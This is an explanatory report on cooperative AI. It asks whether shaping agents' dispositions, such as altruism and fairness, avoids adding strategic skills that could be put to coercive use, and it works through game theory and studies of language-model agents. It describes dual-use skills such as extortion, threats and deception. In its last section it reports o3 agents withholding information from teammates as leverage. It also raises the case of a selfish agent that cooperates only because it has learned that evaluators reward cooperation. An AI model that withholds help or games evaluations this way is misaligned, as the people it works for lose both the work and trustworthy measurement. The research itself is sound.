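# Shaping cooperative dispositions in AI without adding strategic skill

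## What is the difference between a cooperative disposition and a cooperative skill?

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of goals, and agents increasingly deal with other agents that work for someone else. How well they cooperate depends on their dispositions (what they tend to do) and their skills (what they are able to do). Suppose two warehouses, each sharing a loading bay with a neighbour, use AI agents to manage their deliveries. One agent, the forecaster, predicts the neighbour's lorries to the minute, promises to keep the bay clear for them, and then sends its own lorry in just ahead. The other agent, the sharer, tries to split the hours evenly but misjudges when its neighbour needs the bay, so it blocks the bay at busy times and leaves it empty at quiet ones. A software update that improved prediction would help the sharer meet its neighbour's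 needs, but it would also help the forecaster cheat more effectively.

That asymmetry motivates a proposal in AI safety to shape what agents want (concern for others, respect for norms, willingness to compromise) without changing their skills, so that the work produces little competence that anyone could misuse. Whether the proposal is sound depends first on how clearly one can distinguish what an agent wants from what it can do.

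### The terms, and a game

A disposition is what an agent tends to do, given what it can do, while a skill is what it can do if it tries. Many authors call these "propensity" and "capability". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses those terms and supplies test items for 28 propensities, including altruism (valuing other players' gains), cooperativeness (preferring joint outcomes) and competitiveness (preferring to come out ahead). It treats cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate propensities because an agent can score high on both, as players in a team game do.

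Their scoring method also assumes that more of a skill is normally better, whereas a propensity can be too low or too high. Each test item sets a lower and an upper limit for the propensity on a scale from −3 to +3. An agent that has whatever else the item demands responds well when its propensity lies between those limits. Because the limits vary by item, the same agent can be too timid for one decision and too rash for another.

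Cooperative behaviour alone does not reveal a cooperative disposition. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) separates how much agents want to cooperate from how far they have the preconditions for it, such as a means of communicating or a reputation system. An agent may want to cooperate because it values another's success for its own sake, or because that success happens to serve its own goals. If the two agents' interests diverge, only the first kind of agent can be expected to keep helping.

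Perrault and Wilder looked for such differences in a simulated economy where language models earned credits to pay for their own upkeep and chose how to divide pay and tasks with another model. When told in the prompt that future partners would see these choices, OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 gave more weight to the other model's credits, which suggests it was calculating the effect on its reputation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 already valued the other model's credits equally with its own, and this hardly changed. Perrault and Wilder caution that reframing a task can dramatically change how current models behave, so their dispositions may not yet be very settled.

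The standard setting for these questions is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect (serve themselves at the other's expense) without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the agent's points first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

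If the partner cooperates, the agent earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way, and the partner can reason identically, so both end up with 1 point when both could have had 3. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, or is at least tempted to defect, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Arms races and the overuse of shared fisheries are familiar examples.

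The forecaster's predicament is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which more skill at understanding the partner does not help the players. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed cooperative AI as a field of its own, points out that both players already know everything about their situation and that talking would not help them either. The paper contrasts this with a game in which the only problem is missing knowledge. Two researchers must each pick a topic. One strongly prefers a certain topic and would welcome company, while the other will happily work on anything as long as they work together. If the easygoing researcher misjudges what the colleague prefers, they pick different topics and both lose, though neither wished the other any harm. This is the sharer's predicament, and better prediction solves it.

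### Skills with two uses

Building the skills that cooperation needs is the obvious way to make agents cooperate more, but those skills tend to be dual-use, meaning they can help or harm. The three mentioned most often are commitment, modelling others and punishment.

Commitment is the ability to bind oneself credibly to a course of action. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can bind itself to cooperate if and only if its partner does. The partner then gets 3 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, which Dafoe and colleagues say solves the dilemma. They also describe the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. If both swerve, each scores 1. If only one swerves, that driver scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. If neither swerves, both score 0. A driver who conspicuously throws away the steering wheel leaves the other no sensible option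 except to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first. In a 2019 research agenda on conflict among advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation worried about "commitment races" of this kind, in which agents hurry to bind themselves to threats. It also worried that its own line of work might make threats more frequent and more effective by improving the technical understanding of credible commitment.

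Modelling others, also called theory of mind, means inferring what other agents believe, want and will do. A self-driving car needs it to judge whether a pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed the traffic. But an agent that can infer what its partner needs can also use that ability to find its partner's weaknesses. Communication is an especially clear example, because a swindler needs the same abilities as an honest agent dealing with someone whose interests differ from its own. Dafoe and colleagues observe that the honest agent must learn to send messages that others will take as honest, and to tell honest messages from deceptive ones.

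Punishment holds cooperation together when a game repeats. A player using the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the round before. Over ten rounds, a partner who always defects against it collects 5 points once and 1 point nine times, for a total of 14, while a partner who always cooperates collects 30. But a greedier player can use the same power for extortion. Suppose it announces that it will defect in every third round, that its partner must always cooperate, and that it will defect forever if the partner refuses. A partner who submits averages 2 points a round, which is better than the 1 point from mutual defection. The extorter averages about 3.7, which is better than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Both players rely on a credible penalty, and only their demands differ. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit in an introductory course from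 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, lists punishment as dual-use because social norms and extortion both require agents to have some means of sanctioning each other.

Training agents in any of these skills to improve cooperation may therefore also make them better at coercion. This would be spillover, a gain in general or exploitable competence that comes as a by-product of research meant to make AI safer. How much harm it does depends on the agent's goals. *Back-fire Risks* argues that a misaligned system, one whose goals are not what its makers intended, is much more dangerous if it is good at influencing others, which is a reason to go slowly with those skills until researchers are confident that they can get the goals right.

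### From choosing skills to choosing dispositions

The founders of cooperative AI already recognised this distinction. Dafoe and colleagues organised their agenda around four kinds of cooperative capability: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The agenda mostly excluded what agents want. Cooperative AI, they wrote, "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given", and they left shaping those preferences to alignment research. They also acknowledged that many of the capabilities on their list are useful for coercion, and that if competition between groups proves to be a good way to train cooperation, it may be hard to train the cooperative skill without the coercive one.

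Their answer was a conjecture that large, widely distributed increases in cooperative competence tend, on balance, to improve welfare. They called it the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" and gave three reasons for it. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so it harms only outsiders, and only indirectly. Second, gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard remain evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Third, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones in both biological and cultural evolution.

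The cancelling argument matters most because it addresses spillover directly. It needs coercive skill to grow at about the same pace on all sides. This is stipulated in the words "widely distributed", but nothing ensures it, least of all between an AI system and the people it deals with. Dafoe and colleagues say that the argument works best where coercion only redistributes wealth. For destructive coercion, they hope that deterrence will prevent it, and cite the restraint of states with nuclear weapons. But the game of Chicken is still a problem for them, because it shows that perfectly matched gains in skill may not cancel. Two drivers who cannot commit themselves may well both swerve and score 1 each. If both gain an equal power to commit and use it at the same moment, they crash and score nothing.

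Dafoe and colleagues asked whether some capabilities favour cooperation more than coercion. They suggested contracts that bind only when every party consents, rather than one-sided commitments. They also suggested cheap talk, since an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Clifton and Martin (2022, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*) argued in a March 2022 seminar that the Cooperative AI Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid dangerously dual-use ones.

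The idea is an application of differential technology development, which means advancing risk-reducing technologies ahead of risk-increasing ones. In the usual example, the number of people who die on the roads depends a good deal on whether cars or seat belts arrive first. The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted the recommendation as a policy of favoring progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments over progress on capabilities that are also useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others.

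The funder still has to decide which skills to keep, and there may be few. The foundation's examples of double-edged abilities are understanding other agents and making commitments, which make up half of Dafoe and colleagues' list. In *Cooperative AI*, an informal introduction by a member of the foundation's staff, Tilli (2024) recalls a first reaction to that list, which was that deception, manipulation and extortion require these same abilities. Tilli defends the field by arguing that such skills are developing anyway outside it, and that the field should study them and steer their use. This is a fair argument for studying the skills but a weaker one for building them.

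By 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had put a different distinction at the centre of its funding. Its *Research Grants 2025* gave high priority to two areas, cooperation-relevant capabilities and cooperation-relevant propensities. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* defines a propensity, or "disposition", as what a system tends to do. Its examples include valuing a certain conception of fairness, seeking influence over other agents, vengefulness and spite. Some propensities, such as punitiveness, help or harm depending on context, and the foundation warns applicants against altruistic systems that anyone can exploit. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites work on how far the differential development of beneficial capabilities is possible, so that question was still open three years after the seminar.

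Once the two are apart, differential development has another possible application. A funder who cannot tell the safe skills from the dangerous ones might back work on dispositions and leave skills to others. The claim behind this strategy has a weak form and a strong form:

- **Weak form:** work on dispositions adds less exploitable skill than work on skills does.
- **Strong form:** work on dispositions adds almost no exploitable skill.

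The weak form is only a comparison, so it could be true even if training an agent to care about others taught it a good deal about predicting them, as long as training in negotiation or commitment taught it more. Convincing evidence of large spillover from altruism training would refute the strong form but might not refute the weak one. If the strong form holds, a laboratory can pursue cooperative dispositions with little worry about misuse of the by-products, even while alignment remains unsolved. If only the weak form holds, each improvement in goodwill also adds some dangerous competence, and someone has to judge whether the improvement justifies the added risk.

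### Sorting the properties of agents

Both forms assume that we can tell which traits are dispositions. The best list to try this on is in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (Tilli, 2025), which grew out of a workshop with academic and industry researchers. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists 27 properties, in five clusters, that are thought to affect how interactions between agents turn out. Tilli does not claim that any of them is desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it operates. Tilli also does not divide the list into dispositions and skills, but the questions attached to each property make a rough division possible.

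| Property | Question about the agent | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Does it benefit others at a material cost to itself? | Disposition |
| Positional preferences | Does it count others' gains as a bad thing, as in spite? | Disposition |
| Normative compliance | Does it tend to follow the norms it has identified? | Disposition |
| Normative competence | Can it perceive existing norms and reason about them? | Skill |
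| Identifying equilibria | Given others' goals, can it compute the stable outcomes of a game? | Skill |
| Trustworthiness | Does it keep costly commitments, and avoid those it may be unable to keep? | Mixed |
| Exploitability | How easily can others exploit it, and does it protect itself? | Mixed |

Altruism and spite are nearly pure dispositions, since an agent could have either while being hopeless at strategy. Computing equilibria is an equally pure skill, because a spiteful agent and a kind one can run the same calculation. Tilli explicitly distinguishes the ability to deceive from the tendency to do it. In the version of the list posted to a discussion forum, *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, seven entries, including theory of mind, persuasiveness, coerciveness and deception, begin with "Can and does the agent", which combines a question about skill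 with one about disposition. An evaluator who wants to know whether a training method changed only the disposition would have to ask them separately.

Other properties are harder to classify as dispositions or skills. Keeping a promise that has become burdensome is a matter of disposition, but declining to make a promise one will be unable to keep requires forecasting one's own abilities and circumstances, which even a well-intentioned agent can get wrong. Norm-following can also require prediction. Tilli distinguishes an agent that complies whatever the consequences from one that complies strategically to avoid penalties, and only the strategic agent has to work out what others will notice and how they will respond.

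A commenter on Tilli's 2024 introduction argues that many of the traits people value in a partner lie between values and capabilities. For example, being good at building trust is a kind of ability, but one that an agent embodies, and it comes with trade-offs. The AI best suited to building trust probably cannot also be the best liar. If so, some mixed traits would be safer to train than the amount of skill in them suggests. The commenter compares the trade-off to role-playing games, where a character has only so many points to distribute, but gives no evidence from real systems.

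Exploitability is the hardest case for the strong form. An agent can avoid exploitation without any skill by always defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it will then never score 0, but it will also never cooperate. To cooperate with honest partners without being exploited by dishonest ones, it has to respond to the difference between them. Tilli's *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) distinguishes properties that an evaluator can observe in an agent on its own from interactive properties, which show only in relation to other agents. A single choice about who gets how much can reveal something about an agent's altruism, but exploitability shows only against an opponent who tries to exploit the agent. Training against such opponents gives the agent practice at reading them.

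## Why might changing what an agent wants add little to what it can do?

The strong claim that work on dispositions adds almost no exploitable skill depends on a simple model of an agent as a planner plus a utility function. The planner predicts the result of each available action, including how other agents will respond, and searches for the action whose predicted result scores highest under the utility function. A satellite navigation system works in roughly this way, with the driver choosing the destination and the device finding the route. Changing the destination doesn't add any roads to the device's map.

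Suppose an agent's utility function can count other agents' payoffs as well as its own. A developer who wants a more considerate agent can raise the weight on those payoffs from zero. The agent will then choose different actions, but its predictions will be exactly as accurate as before. A thief who copies the agent and sets the weight back to zero gets the agent the developer started with. If the developer had improved the agent's planning instead, the thief would get that improvement too. If agents' preferences really are separate from their prediction and planning in this way, shaping those preferences adds nothing to their strategic skill.

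The argument holds only if the planner and the utility function are separate and stay separate while the agent learns. It also omits that a new goal can change how useful accurate predictions are, even though it cannot make predictions more accurate.

### How much concern changes the best move

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows this with a little algebra. Write the agent's utility as

U = own payoff + w × partner's payoff

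where w is the weight on the partner. A selfish agent has w = 0, and an agent with w = 1 values its partner's points as much as its own. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0.

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4.

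When the agent's weight on its partner's points is below 1/4, defection is dominant, meaning it is the better move whatever the partner does. Above 2/3, cooperation is dominant. In between, the agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. It defects against a cooperator because it gains 2 points and gives too little weight to the 3 its partner loses. It cooperates with a defector because it loses only 1 point and its partner gains 4. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, reach the same thresholds in slightly different notation. They call the in-between type a "conditional defector" and describe it as antisocial, since it cooperates with the selfish and defects against altruists.

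Unlike the other two, an agent of this type benefits from predicting its partner's move. Suppose w = 1/2 and the partner cooperates two times in three. An agent that can't predict when the partner will cooperate gets an average utility of 3.83 from either move. An agent that can predict this gets 5 when the partner cooperates and 2.5 when the partner defects, for an average of 4.17, which is a third of a point higher. If w is below 1/4 or above 2/3, the forecast doesn't help, because the best move is the same either way. The half-caring agent uses its forecast to exploit its partners, defecting exactly when they are going to cooperate.

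More generally, the agent needs only one number about its partner, the probability q that the partner will cooperate. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives a cut-off that for these payoffs comes to

w = (1 + q) / (4 − q)

and the agent should cooperate when its own w is above it. The cut-off is 1/4 when the agent is sure that its partner will defect, 3/7 when it thinks the chances are even, and 2/3 when it is sure that its partner will cooperate. The more an agent trusts its partner in this game, the more altruism it needs to keep from taking advantage.

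Strong concern for others can therefore reduce the need for prediction, while moderate concern can raise it. A developer who starts with a selfish agent and gradually raises w will pass through a range where modelling others is useful. Stopping at 1/2 gives the agent a use for the skill that the strategy was supposed to leave unchanged. A selfish agent also has no use for prediction in a single round, since it always defects, but prediction becomes useful when the game repeats, because it then matters whether the partner will retaliate.

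### Measuring concern as an angle

Psychologists usually state concern for others as an angle, called social value orientation. In the version that Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, use, a person makes six choices about how to divide points with someone else. The angle is then

orientation = arctan [ (average given to other − 50) / (average kept for self − 50) ]

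People below −12.04 degrees count as competitive, those between −12.04 and 22.45 as individualistic, those between 22.45 and 57.15 as cooperative, and those above 57.15 as altruistic.

If an agent with weight w could choose any point on a circle centered on an even split of 50 and 50, it would choose the point at an angle of arctan w. The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 therefore correspond to angles of about 14 and 34 degrees, which do not match the boundaries between the psychologists' categories. The psychologists would class an agent at 30 degrees as cooperative, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma above it would defect if it was sure its partner would cooperate.

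The real test is less precise than the circle. The options in each of its six questions lie along a straight line, so an agent with a fixed w will usually choose one end or the other. If we work through the questions, agents with w = 0.6 and w = 0.9 both score about 37 degrees, although the first would exploit a reliable cooperator and the second would never defect. Agents with w = 0.1 and w = 0.3 both score about 8 degrees, although they also fall on different sides of a threshold. A developer could not rely on this test to keep an agent out of the range where prediction is useful.

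### Generosity and fairness have different effects

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation gives each player 4.5 points instead of 3, cooperating with a cooperator is better when w is above 1/9, while cooperating with a defector still requires w above 1/4. An agent with w between 1/9 and 1/4 does best by copying its partner, which makes it a conditional cooperator. It needs to predict its partner just as much as the conditional defector does, but it uses the prediction to reward cooperation.

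Salahshour and Couzin simulated populations of 10,000 initially selfish agents that chose their moves by utility but reproduced according to the points they earned. When mutual cooperation was worth less than 4 points, defectors took over. When it was worth more, conditional cooperators could exist and cooperation evolved. The simulation assumes that every agent knows exactly how altruistic its partner is, so it doesn't test how much skill agents would need to work this out. Hashidate drops that assumption and finds that games where conditional cooperators can exist can have two stable outcomes. Agents with the same preferences and payoffs may all cooperate or all defect, depending on what they expect of each other.

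The thresholds also depend on how one writes the preference. A well-known alternative to a weighted sum is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal results. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, gave this formula for two players:

U = own − α × max(partner − own, 0) − β × max(own − partner, 0)

Here α measures how much the agent minds being behind and β how much it minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more. With more than two players, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages. A person with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. A person with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25. In effect, the agent puts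 a positive weight on its partner's payoff when it is ahead, which is generosity, and a negative weight when it is behind, which is close to spite.

In the original game, an inequity-averse agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5β by defecting, so it cooperates if β is above 2/5. Facing a defector, it gets −5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it always defects. Therefore, no degree of inequity aversion makes cooperation dominant. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the agent should cooperate only if it is at least 86% sure that its partner will.

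*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) offers a third version. It defines a game's "altruism level" as the smallest weight on others at which the best outcome for the group becomes stable, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. For the weighted sum in this game, that level is 2/3. The paper then replaces each player's payoff with its logarithm, which favours even splits. Logarithms need positive payoffs, so we add 1 point to every payoff, which doesn't change the level for the weighted sum. With logarithms, the altruism level falls to 0.29.

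| Preference | Defection is dominant | Best move depends on partner | Cooperation is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of payoffs | w below 0.25 | w from 0.25 to 0.67: do the opposite | w above 0.67 |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | w below 0.29 | w from 0.29 to 0.63: do the same | w above 0.63 |
| Inequity aversion | β below 0.4 | β above 0.4: do the same | Never |

In this game, a developer can make an agent generous enough that it doesn't need to predict what others will do, but making it fair in Fehr and Schmidt's sense doesn't remove that need, however strong the fairness. This matters for the strategy because an agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit, which makes fairness the more attractive disposition.

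### Agents that act for people

Most AI agents will act on someone's behalf, so their preferences can differ from those of the people they serve and from each other's. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model this as a game in which each human, called a principal, leaves every decision to their own AI agent. Each outcome has a score for every agent and every principal. They study how far the principals' average score falls below the highest average they could have had.

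Two bands of Stone Age hunters who share their food can each gather fruit or hunt a mammoth. If both gather, their food is worth 2. If only one hunts, it is worth 1, because a single band can't bring down a mammoth. If both hunt, it is worth 10. The bands want the same thing, but if each expects the other to gather, both will gather and cooperation will fail, leaving them with 2 instead of 10.

Now suppose each band sends a robot instead. If the robots prefer fruit and nuts to the mammoth steak their owners want, they may work together perfectly and still bring home the wrong food every day, which is a failure of alignment. Or suppose the robots share their owners' tastes and hunt together, but one robot's utilities run on a scale ten times larger than the other's. A plan that maximises the robots' total utility will then favour that robot's band in dividing the meat, even if the other band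 is hungrier. Sourbut and colleagues trace losses of this kind to poor calibration between agents and principals.

Their main theorem combines the three:

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + cooperation failure + miscalibration

The misalignment term grows with the distance between each agent's preferences and its principal's. Sourbut and colleagues measure that distance after putting all utilities on a common scale, so that two ways of writing the same preferences count as identical. The cooperation term measures how far the agents fall short by their own utilities. They can fall short because individual agents respond badly to each other or because they cannot escape a trap like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The miscalibration term is zero if every agent's utility is in the same proportion to its principal's, or if all the agents have identical preferences.

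Sourbut and colleagues consider four measures: how well each agent's preferences match its principal's, how well the agents' preferences match each other's, how capable each agent is individually, and how capable the agents are as a group. They prove that we can fix any three of these and still find a game in which the fourth takes any value we choose from 0 to 1. Goodwill and competence can therefore occur in any combination, which supports the claim that they are different things and that an agent can have more of one without more of the other.

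Sourbut and colleagues' proof that alignment and capability are independent supports this idea less than it may seem to. They required independence before choosing their measures, and it follows largely from defining alignment as a property of the game and capability as a property of how the agents play it. Their proof also varies the match between agent and principal by changing only what the principal wants, whereas a developer who wants a better-disposed agent has to change the agent.

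Changing the agent can change several measures at once. If two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma are each given a weight of w = 1, they have identical preferences, so the match between them is perfect and both cooperate. But if each principal wants only its own points, the match between agent and principal falls from 1 to about 0.45 on the scale used in Sourbut and colleagues' experiments. The principals still get 3 points each, the best average available. The theorem sets only an upper limit on their loss, and here the actual loss is below that limit.

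Changing an agent's goal can also change its measured capability. Sourbut and colleagues define an agent's individual capability as how much of the available utility it obtains, given what the other agents do. A selfish agent that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets the maximum score of 1 without predicting anything. If a developer changes the weight it places on its partner's payoff to 1/2 without improving its planner, it will score 0 each time it guesses its partner's move wrongly. The agent has lost no ability, but its new goal requires it to predict its partner's move, which it was never able to do.

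### What training does to the argument

Generosity and knife skills are independent in the same logical sense, since a cook can have either without the other. But a cook who becomes generous and starts volunteering every night in a soup kitchen will get better with a knife. So even when two qualities are independent, a particular way of changing one may also change the other.

Developers can rarely edit a utility function directly. In reinforcement learning, they score an agent's actions and adjust its neural network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. They can easily add w to the score, but training then adjusts any part of the network that helps to raise the score, including the parts that predict other agents. With w = 1/2, accurate predictions earn a higher score, so training will tend to improve them. With w above 2/3, they no longer raise the score in a single round of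 the Prisoner's Dilemma. They still do in many other situations, because helping a partner often requires knowing what it needs. The well-meaning agent that kept blocking its neighbour's loading bay lacked that knowledge. A thief who reset the weight after this sort of training would get a more capable agent than the original, though it would take training experiments to measure how much more capable.

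McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents on a game in which two players collect coloured coins. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2 points. They gave each agent a social value orientation of 0 or 45 degrees and, separately, made some agents less competent by replacing half of their actions with random ones. Human players rated the 45-degree agents as warmer and the agents without the random actions as more competent, so disposition and competence appear to be independently adjustable.

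However, the competence dial only added noise after training, while the orientation dial acted during training and changed what the agents learned. Selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave their partner's coins alone. Prosocial agents learned more slowly but did learn to leave those coins alone. A selfish agent gets the same reward from a coin of either colour, so it has much less reason to tell them apart. Noticing a coin's colour is a harmless skill, but the orientation dial could equally have given agents a reason to learn a harmful one.

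A trained network also need not contain a separate planner and utility function. Training rewards the network for its actions, and many internal arrangements can produce the same actions. One network might predict results and then score them. Another might have learned many habits that suit a weight of w = 1, with no planner that would work equally well for w = 0. The second network has no separate w that a developer could raise or a thief could reset.

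Prompting a language model is the closest thing to adjusting how much weight an agent gives to others' payoffs. Saponara and colleagues gave eight models a prompt that listed one person's six choices about dividing points and told the model to act accordingly. The models then played a game in which two players take turns either to end the game and take three-quarters of a growing pot, or to pass. The more the listed choices favoured the other person, the less likely the models generally were to take the money. The one exception was the last turn of a version in which passing would have left both players with nothing. The same network could act on many different preferences without any training, and so without any new skill. This is good evidence that an agent's preferences can be changed in practice without changing how well it can play, although the models' own measured orientation towards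 others shifted with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

It is less clear that the models were planning. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to human play in one version of the game, yet it usually failed a test of whether it understood the rules. It may have learned only that kind people choose to pass. If so, the prompt changed the type of person the model imitated, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether the model was planning.

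An agent's behaviour alone does not determine its goals and abilities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a planner paired with a reward function, which corresponds to the utility function in this report. They show that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner, because one can always suppose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

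Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out such oddities either. If we reverse all of a person's goals and also suppose that the person plans to achieve as little of them as possible, the resulting explanation predicts the same behaviour and is hardly more complicated. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann had human preferences in mind, but their proof uses nothing specific to humans.

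Suppose an agent always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma before training and always cooperates after it. Its weight on others may have risen above 2/3 while its planner stayed the same, which is the intended result. But it may still be selfish and have become worse at planning, so that it now picks the move that is worse for it. Or it may still be selfish and have become better at modelling others, so that it has worked out that its evaluators reward cooperation. In this last case, training has added the skill that the developer hoped to avoid adding, yet the agent's moves in the game are the same as in the other two. The evaluator could test for that skill separately, for instance by rewarding the agent for predicting what others will do, but would have to assume that the agent was trying its best.

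## Can willingness and competence be told apart in current models?

An evaluator who controls the task can try to separate an agent's willingness from its competence, which is impossible from watching its moves alone. If one step depends on willingness and another on competence, a program can do one step and leave the other to the agent. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried this on teams of language models.

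### Taking over half of the task

In their game, ten copies of the same model play office workers for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four of the 100 pieces of information spread around the office. A public directory shows who holds which pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask colleagues for pieces, send them pieces and submit any finished task. Each submitted task earns $10,000 and is replaced by a new one. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps a copy. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

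The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever other agents ask for and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that followed this policy finished 204 tasks on average. Yadav and colleagues reported eight models' scores as percentages of that figure, then ran two more versions of the game. In one, the program made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to decide whether to answer them. In the other, the program answered every request honestly, so the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work.

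| Model | Normal game | Requests automated (willingness) | Replies automated (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

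OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9% when it only had to ask and submit, but 15.2% when the team depended on its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at answering colleagues but bad at asking. A single difference in ability can't explain why o3 scored far above Gemini 2.5 Flash in one version and far below it in the other, so the models must differ in at least two separate ways.

It is less certain that the second column measures willingness, though there is some direct evidence for o3. Each agent wrote down private thoughts before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched them for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When the researchers paid $1,000 for each piece of information sent, o3's output rose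 from 34 tasks to 100.

But in one of the quoted o3 thoughts, the agent gives a different reason for waiting, which is that it wants to keep the pieces it needs. Senders always keep a copy, so an agent that holds back for this reason has misunderstood the rules. The word "transferring" in the instructions may have encouraged the mistake. An agent that believes it will lose whatever information it sends could care about the group's revenue and still hesitate to send.

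### The odd case of o3-mini

The results for the smaller o3-mini are a more serious problem for the method. It reached 50.4% in the normal game, where it had to make requests as well as answer them, but only 17.2% when the program made the requests. GPT-5-mini also fell, from 38.6% to 18.6%. If automating the requests only removed one of the agents' jobs, a team should do at least as well with automation as without it.

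Part of the explanation is that agents in this version still had to submit their own finished tasks, and o3-mini did this less often. In the normal game, it submitted 95.4% of the tasks it was able to complete, compared with 60.7% when requests were automated. If it had submitted all of them, its score would have been about 28%, and probably higher, because an agent gets a new task only when it submits an old one. The same correction would raise o3's score from 15.2% to about 36%. The uncorrected scores therefore don't measure only willingness to share.

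Another part may be arithmetic, because each task needs four pieces. With requests automated, o3-mini's rate of honest replies fell modestly, from 94.6% to 76.5%. If each piece depended on a single request, all four would arrive 80% of the time at the higher rate but only 34% of the time at the lower one. Agents can ask again in the next round, so the real effect is smaller, but small lapses in sharing still cause a disproportionate drop in finished tasks.

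Deliberate withholding does not convincingly explain why o3-mini answered fewer requests. Only 0.1% of its thoughts contained the phrases that were so common in o3's. Its runs averaged just 27 finished tasks, so the phrases were not rare merely because things were going well. The agents may have been overloaded, because the program asks every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini's teams exchanged roughly 820 messages per run instead of 450. Alternatively, an agent that no longer makes its own requests may lose track of what its tasks need. Yadav and colleagues do not test either explanation, and they class o3-mini with o3 as a model that chooses not to share.

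Automating one side of an exchange therefore changes the other. o3 submitted every task it could when the program answered its requests, but fewer than half when the program made the requests, so its competence at submitting depended on what else it had to handle. A cleaner test of willingness would have the program submit finished tasks too, and keep the number of incoming requests the same as in the normal game. The researchers also tried a three-line protocol telling agents to request, send and submit, which was meant for models that lacked competence. They had classed GPT-5-mini as unwilling, yet the protocol helped it more than payment for sharing did (99% against 75%).

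### Similar skill, different cooperation

An evaluator can give many models the same large set of games and see which scores vary, instead of intervening in one task. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Others tested coordination, where players gain by matching each other's choices, or strategic depth, where a player must work out several steps of "what will they think I will do". Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number. The moves had neutral labels such as J and F.

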